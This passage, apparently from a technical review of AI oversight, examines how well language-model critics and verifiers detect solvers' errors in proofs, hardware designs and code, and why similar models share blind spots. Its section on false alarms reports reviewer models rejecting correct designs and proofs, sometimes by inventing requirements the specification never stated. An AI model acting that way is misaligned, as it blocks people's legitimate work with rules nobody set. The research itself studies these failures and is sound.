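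The report gives no sizes or measurements for the failed critic, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) gives the rule some support. In its system, which improves a model's instructions instead of its parameters, replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 3-billion one lowered performance by 9.5 points. But Liu, Ye and colleagues' solver improved with a critic about a fifth of its size. Their critic judged short slices, had already learned from o4-mini's verdicts, and earned part of its reward for agreeing with the final answer. Yan Wang's critic only had to recognise which reasoning was generated, and it could do that from any telltale pattern.

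## Whether critics find the errors solvers make

A critic can help a solver only if it finds the errors the solver makes. Accuracy alone is poor evidence of this because it can lump together four different abilities: recognizing that an answer is wrong, locating the first error, explaining it correctly, and reporting no error when there is none.

Suppose a solver is asked for every solution of *x*² = 3*x*. It divides both sides by *x*, gets *x* = 3, and misses *x* = 0. A critic that rejects the answer because 3² isn't 9 has reached the right verdict through a false claim. Another critic might object to the division on the grounds that you can never divide an equation by a variable. It has found the error but explained it wrongly, since the division is fine whenever *x* can't be zero. A critic that rejects every answer would also be right here, and you could only detect the problem by giving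 it a correct solution.

### Verdicts, locations and reasons

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verifiers could tell if a solution was correct and whether they could locate errors, using the same set of solutions for both. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. The scores below are *balanced F1*, the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.

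| Verifier | Is the whole solution correct? | Where is the first error, if any? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The first column is easier to score well on because a verifier can reject a wrong solution by objecting to a correct step. On ProcessBench, a 2024 test with mostly easier problems and weaker solvers, Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 at finding the first error. On the harder solutions, the weaker verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly every step.

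In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. That is like concluding that *x*² and 3*x* are the same expression because they agree at *x* = 3. An open model with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the error.

*AdvancedMathBench* also tests explanations. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, separating fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Each verifier gave a verdict and its reasons. A meta-verifier then compared those reasons with the expert's analysis, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

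| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for adequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 did not give adequate reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. This matters a lot if a judge has to check the objection or a solver has to act on it, but hardly at all if a developer uses only the verdict.

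These proofs were harder to judge than typical ones because the researchers had a smaller model check each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. Stronger models have also appeared since.

Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across eleven models. But proof-writing ability was barely correlated with overall verifier scores (0.21), because some strong models also rejected many valid proofs. A model can also miss kinds of errors that it rarely makes. Structural faults, such as an incomplete argument, appeared in only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, but in 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted.

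Critics have trouble locating an error even when they have the correct solution. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave critics a reference solution and asked them to quote the faulty sentences in wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of the answers. Qwen3-1.7B, which was checking its own work, did so in 18% to 21%. GPT-5.2's figure may be too high because the model also helped decide which marked errors counted.

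Maniparambil and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, in which the model wrote no critique. They put the reference solution in the model's context and measured how much this changed the probability it gave each word of the wrong answer. The changes were hardly any larger at the errors than elsewhere. They conclude that the model has to search for an error, and that it does so only when it writes out a comparison of the answer with the reference solution. A verifier that outputs only a score may therefore carry little information about where an answer went wrong.

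### False alarms

On other tasks, models reject too much correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models review short hardware designs in the language Verilog. Each of 114 specifications came with a correct design and a faulty one, and the models saw one design at a time. They accepted the faulty design in 59 of 1,368 reviews (4%) but rejected the correct one in 325 of 1,368 (24%). The best models rejected about 2% of correct designs, and the worst rejected 59%.

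Some of the false alarms came from misapplied rules of the language, and others from invented requirements, such as a particular way of resetting a circuit that the specification never mentioned. On average, the models named the real defect in 94% of their correct detections, a higher share than the verifiers of advanced proofs managed. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse than that average. It flagged 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained only 41%.

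One easily fixed cause of false alarms was that the models, by default, gave their verdict before their reasons. In 15 cases, a model's reasons supported the opposite verdict. When Mahmud had the models trace the logic and write their reasons first, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Telling it to trace the logic after giving the verdict did not help.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a model reviewed programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific calculation. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, eight readings flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, some of them because they didn't solve the entire problem. Naming the step in the prompt cut this to 36.0%, but it also cut the share of faulty programs flagged from 87.7% to 72.8%.

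These results suggest that no single correction would work for all critics. Claude Opus 4.8 would need to be stricter on advanced proofs, while GPT-5.5 was already too strict in some respects. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for things like routine omissions or harmless choices of notation.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Natural errors are expensive to label, so many researchers plant errors instead. Planted errors are a good substitute only if critics respond to them much as they do to natural ones.

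Mahmud could compare natural and planted bugs directly because 42 of the designs had one of each. The twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions at nearly the same rate in both tests, so greater strictness doesn't explain the lower miss rate on planted bugs. A planted bug typically flips one comparison or swaps one operator, which makes it inconsistent with the surrounding code. When a model misinterprets the specification, the whole design it writes may be consistent with that mistake.

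The natural bugs here came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are much weaker than the best reviewers. A solver as strong as its critic could make errors that are harder to find.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap. Five models reviewing code changes had F1 scores of up to 0.847 when the test included planted bugs, but only 0.066 on real bugs alone. The planted bugs were small, familiar and unambiguous, with a median length of five lines. Size probably explains part of the drop, since the models also did much worse on large changes in general. Some real bugs also couldn't be identified from the code the models saw. For example, whether a database query is too slow depends on how much data it will handle.

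Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. The bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT were harder for people to spot than ChatGPT's real ones. Training on planted errors may also teach the wrong skill, even when they look just like natural ones.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, showed that training small models on planted errors in four-digit multiplication did not teach them to correct their own. They inserted wrong steps into correct calculations and trained the models to announce the mistake and redo the step. They had studied the models' natural errors first, so the planted errors closely resembled them. For each of 100 calculations that gemma-3 had got wrong, they drew 10,000 planted errors, and the draws included the model's exact mistake 99% of the time.

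After training, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. On small sudoku puzzles, a Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to context, because planted errors are placed at random, whereas natural ones occur where something in the problem causes the model to make a mistake. If a certain run of digits makes the model fail to carry a 1, the same digits may make it accept the wrong sum when it checks. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were correcting the kind of errors they make themselves, so a separate, stronger critic might do better.

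Errors also become harder to detect as solvers improve. *Variation in Verification* used fifteen models as both solvers and verifiers, and verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong answers when the solver was stronger. Harder problems, by contrast, mainly made verifiers less likely to recognise correct answers.

One likely reason is that strong solvers check their work as they write. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. When Qwen3's final answer contains an error, the model has often already checked its work and missed the error.

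### Mistakes that models share

A second model might catch what the first one missed, unless both tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options per question. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

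Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The second finding is worrying for oversight because developers will want to use accurate models as critics. Part of the pattern may be harmless, though, because when the answer key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error.

A judge that makes the same mistake as the solver will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how strongly this affects judges. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are accurate, so they compared the models' agreement with what chance would produce:

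similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

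Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable.

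Later studies found the same tendency in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weak models had as many votes as strong ones.

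*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they appear, because forecasters can make the same error without overlooking anything. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points.

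### Checking one's own work and another model's

The closest match to a solver is the solver itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. Tsui planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. The *blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

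If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own answer, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average across fourteen models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, which shows that these models could often correct the mistake but didn't try.

A critic normally reads the answer as someone else's work, which should remove this kind of blind spot. But changing the apparent author was not nearly enough for natural errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made unprompted and presented them as another author's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of these mistakes.

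A verifier might also accept its own wrong answers because it is lenient, or because any verifier would find those errors hard to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) accounts for both possibilities statistically, using questions about medical images. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own comparable errors.

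This favours a critic from another model family. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine kinds of task using *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time. If a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 77% of the answers it accepts are correct, so its gain is 17 points. If the solver checks itself and accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 4 points.

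Verification generally helped most when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, and least when a model checked its own answers. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them worse at checking their own answers but better at checking those of models from other families. Verification also helped more on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

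Other comparisons don't separate a critic's independence from its strength. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, and a lightweight outside model was no better than the original one. Song also couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews.

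Which of two critics finds more errors can depend on how serious an objection must be to count. Dong replaced an outside reviewer with a stronger model from the company whose model had written the code. When only objections serious enough to block the code counted, the share of faulty programs flagged over eight readings fell by 26 points. When every objection counted, the same-company model flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs, against 34.5% for the outside reviewer, but it also flagged 34.0% of the correct ones, against 19.3%. A comparison of two critics is therefore of little use without their false-alarm rates.

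When debate training uses one model as both solver and critic, the critic may miss the same errors as the solver. Training could reduce this overlap by rewarding the critic for checking what the solver didn't. But in a debate without labels, the critic earns no reward for an error it never mentions, so training can't reinforce finding it. Most of the tests above used models not trained as critics, so they can't show how much training would help.

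### Repeated checks

Repeated checking helps more when the passes are independent. If each pass has a 60% chance of catching a flaw, eight independent passes all miss it 0.07% of the time (0.4⁸). But if the critic can't detect 15% of flaws, the miss rate stays near 15% after eight passes or eighty. Repeated checking can also reject sound proofs. If each pass has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, requiring all eight to accept a proof rejects 34% of sound ones.

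*AdvancedMathBench* and Dong both measured what happens in practice. The trained verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* follows that rule. Dong used programs that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and flagged a program if any of eight readings raised a serious objection. The middle column shows what eight independent passes would achieve if every proof or program had the same chance of rejection.

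| | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | over 99.9% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Faulty programs flagged | 10.7% | 60% | 30.0% |

The eight passes on each proof mostly gave the same results, which kept false alarms low, but all eight missed 15% of the invalid proofs. The test used only 94 proofs, and the selection favoured those on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. Repeated passes might help even less on ordinary proofs.

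Most of the verifier's skill came from its training. The base model rejected 51.6% of the invalid proofs. Rewarding only its verdicts raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding its reasons as well raised it to 72.1%. Training on about 2,000 expert annotations raised it to 79.8%, but many of the annotated proofs were invalid, and the verifier then accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. The researchers rebalanced the training data by adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections.

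In Dong's test, each extra reading caught a few more faulty programs, and the eighth raised the share caught by about 2 percentage points. Together, the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling twenty readings from three groups of models caught 48.2% of the faulty programs but flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

A majority vote avoids the growth in false alarms but does little else when the votes agree. Mahmud drew five verdicts per hardware design from each of three models. All five matched for 93% to 94% of the designs, and accuracy didn't improve. Pandit and colleagues found that voting over as many as sixteen quick readings barely helped gpt-oss-20B judge the steps of a proof. Letting it reason for longer in a single reading raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that longer reasoning helps more because a proof has to be followed step by step.

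### What a proof checker can settle

A formal proof checker such as Lean can label proofs without relying on a model's judgment, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and axioms by fixed rules. When a solver writes in Lean, the checker also shows which step it can't confirm, so a developer can collect natural errors in formal proofs without paying experts to find them.

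Critics mostly have to review informal work. Someone must translate that work into a formal language before a proof checker can label it, and the translation can change the claim. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. A careless translation of the statement that *n* − 1 is less than *n* for every natural number *n* is therefore false at *n* = 0. A critic trained on the resulting label would learn to reject the original statement, which is true.

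A checker such as Lean gives better evidence about whether a theorem is true than about whether a particular informal proof is valid, because the proof must first be translated. If Lean accepts the translation, the theorem is true, but the translator may have repaired a gap in the informal proof. If the translation fails, the informal proof may still be sound, because the translator may have been unable to fill in a routine step.

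Checking a critic's objection with a program is most useful when the critic makes a definite claim. If a proof assumes that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, and the critic objects that this fails at *n* = 40, a program can confirm that the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41. A program can't settle whether a true step needs more explanation, which the models and the experts often disagreed about.

Outside mathematics, automatic checks can be wrong about what counts as an error. Six of the 120 faulty hardware designs that Mahmud first collected turned out to be equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. These six made up half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

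Dong found a similar problem with software tests. The first three groups of reviewers never caught 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two models later judged that for 44 of those 57, the specification didn't settle the behaviour that the hidden test required. If they were right, no critic could have known from the specification that those 44 programs were wrong. One of the two models had also run the study, so people should check those judgments.

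Automatic checks can also miss errors that a reader would notice. In another test, Dong used a program to check whether the numbers in scientific reports matched the results files and logs they came from. The program flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch but none of the 25 in which the report, results files and logs all contained the same wrong result. A reviewing model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

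### When nobody has the answer

When there is no ground truth, errors found later can serve as labels. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a test built from bugs that people found and fixed in real software projects. The best reviewing agent identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the code, but only 64.2% of those that escaped this review and were found later. The test excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be even harder to catch. The figures also count a bug as caught if it appears among the agent's top five comments, so false alarms in the other comments don't lower the score.

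Measuring false alarms is just as difficult. Dong read the reviewer's objections to reports and datasets that were supposed to be clean, and found that some identified real defects accidentally introduced while Dong was preparing the material. Without this check, the study would have counted those correct objections as false alarms.

Two critics' findings can give a rough estimate of the total number of errors, including those both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, from how many animals they catch twice. If critics find errors independently, the total is about the number found by one times the number found by the other, divided by the number found by both. This method can be checked against Dong's test on scientific data, where Dong planted faults in 140 items. An automatic validator flagged 92 of them and a reviewing model flagged 65, with 45 flagged by both. The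 estimate is 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, close to the actual 140.

The method worked there because a fixed program and a language model miss different errors. Two similar language models would give a much worse estimate. Suppose a report contains 100 errors, 40 of which neither model can detect, and each model independently finds 60% of the rest. Each finds about 36 errors, about 22 of which the other also finds. The estimate comes out near 60 because the 40 undetectable errors don't affect the calculation.
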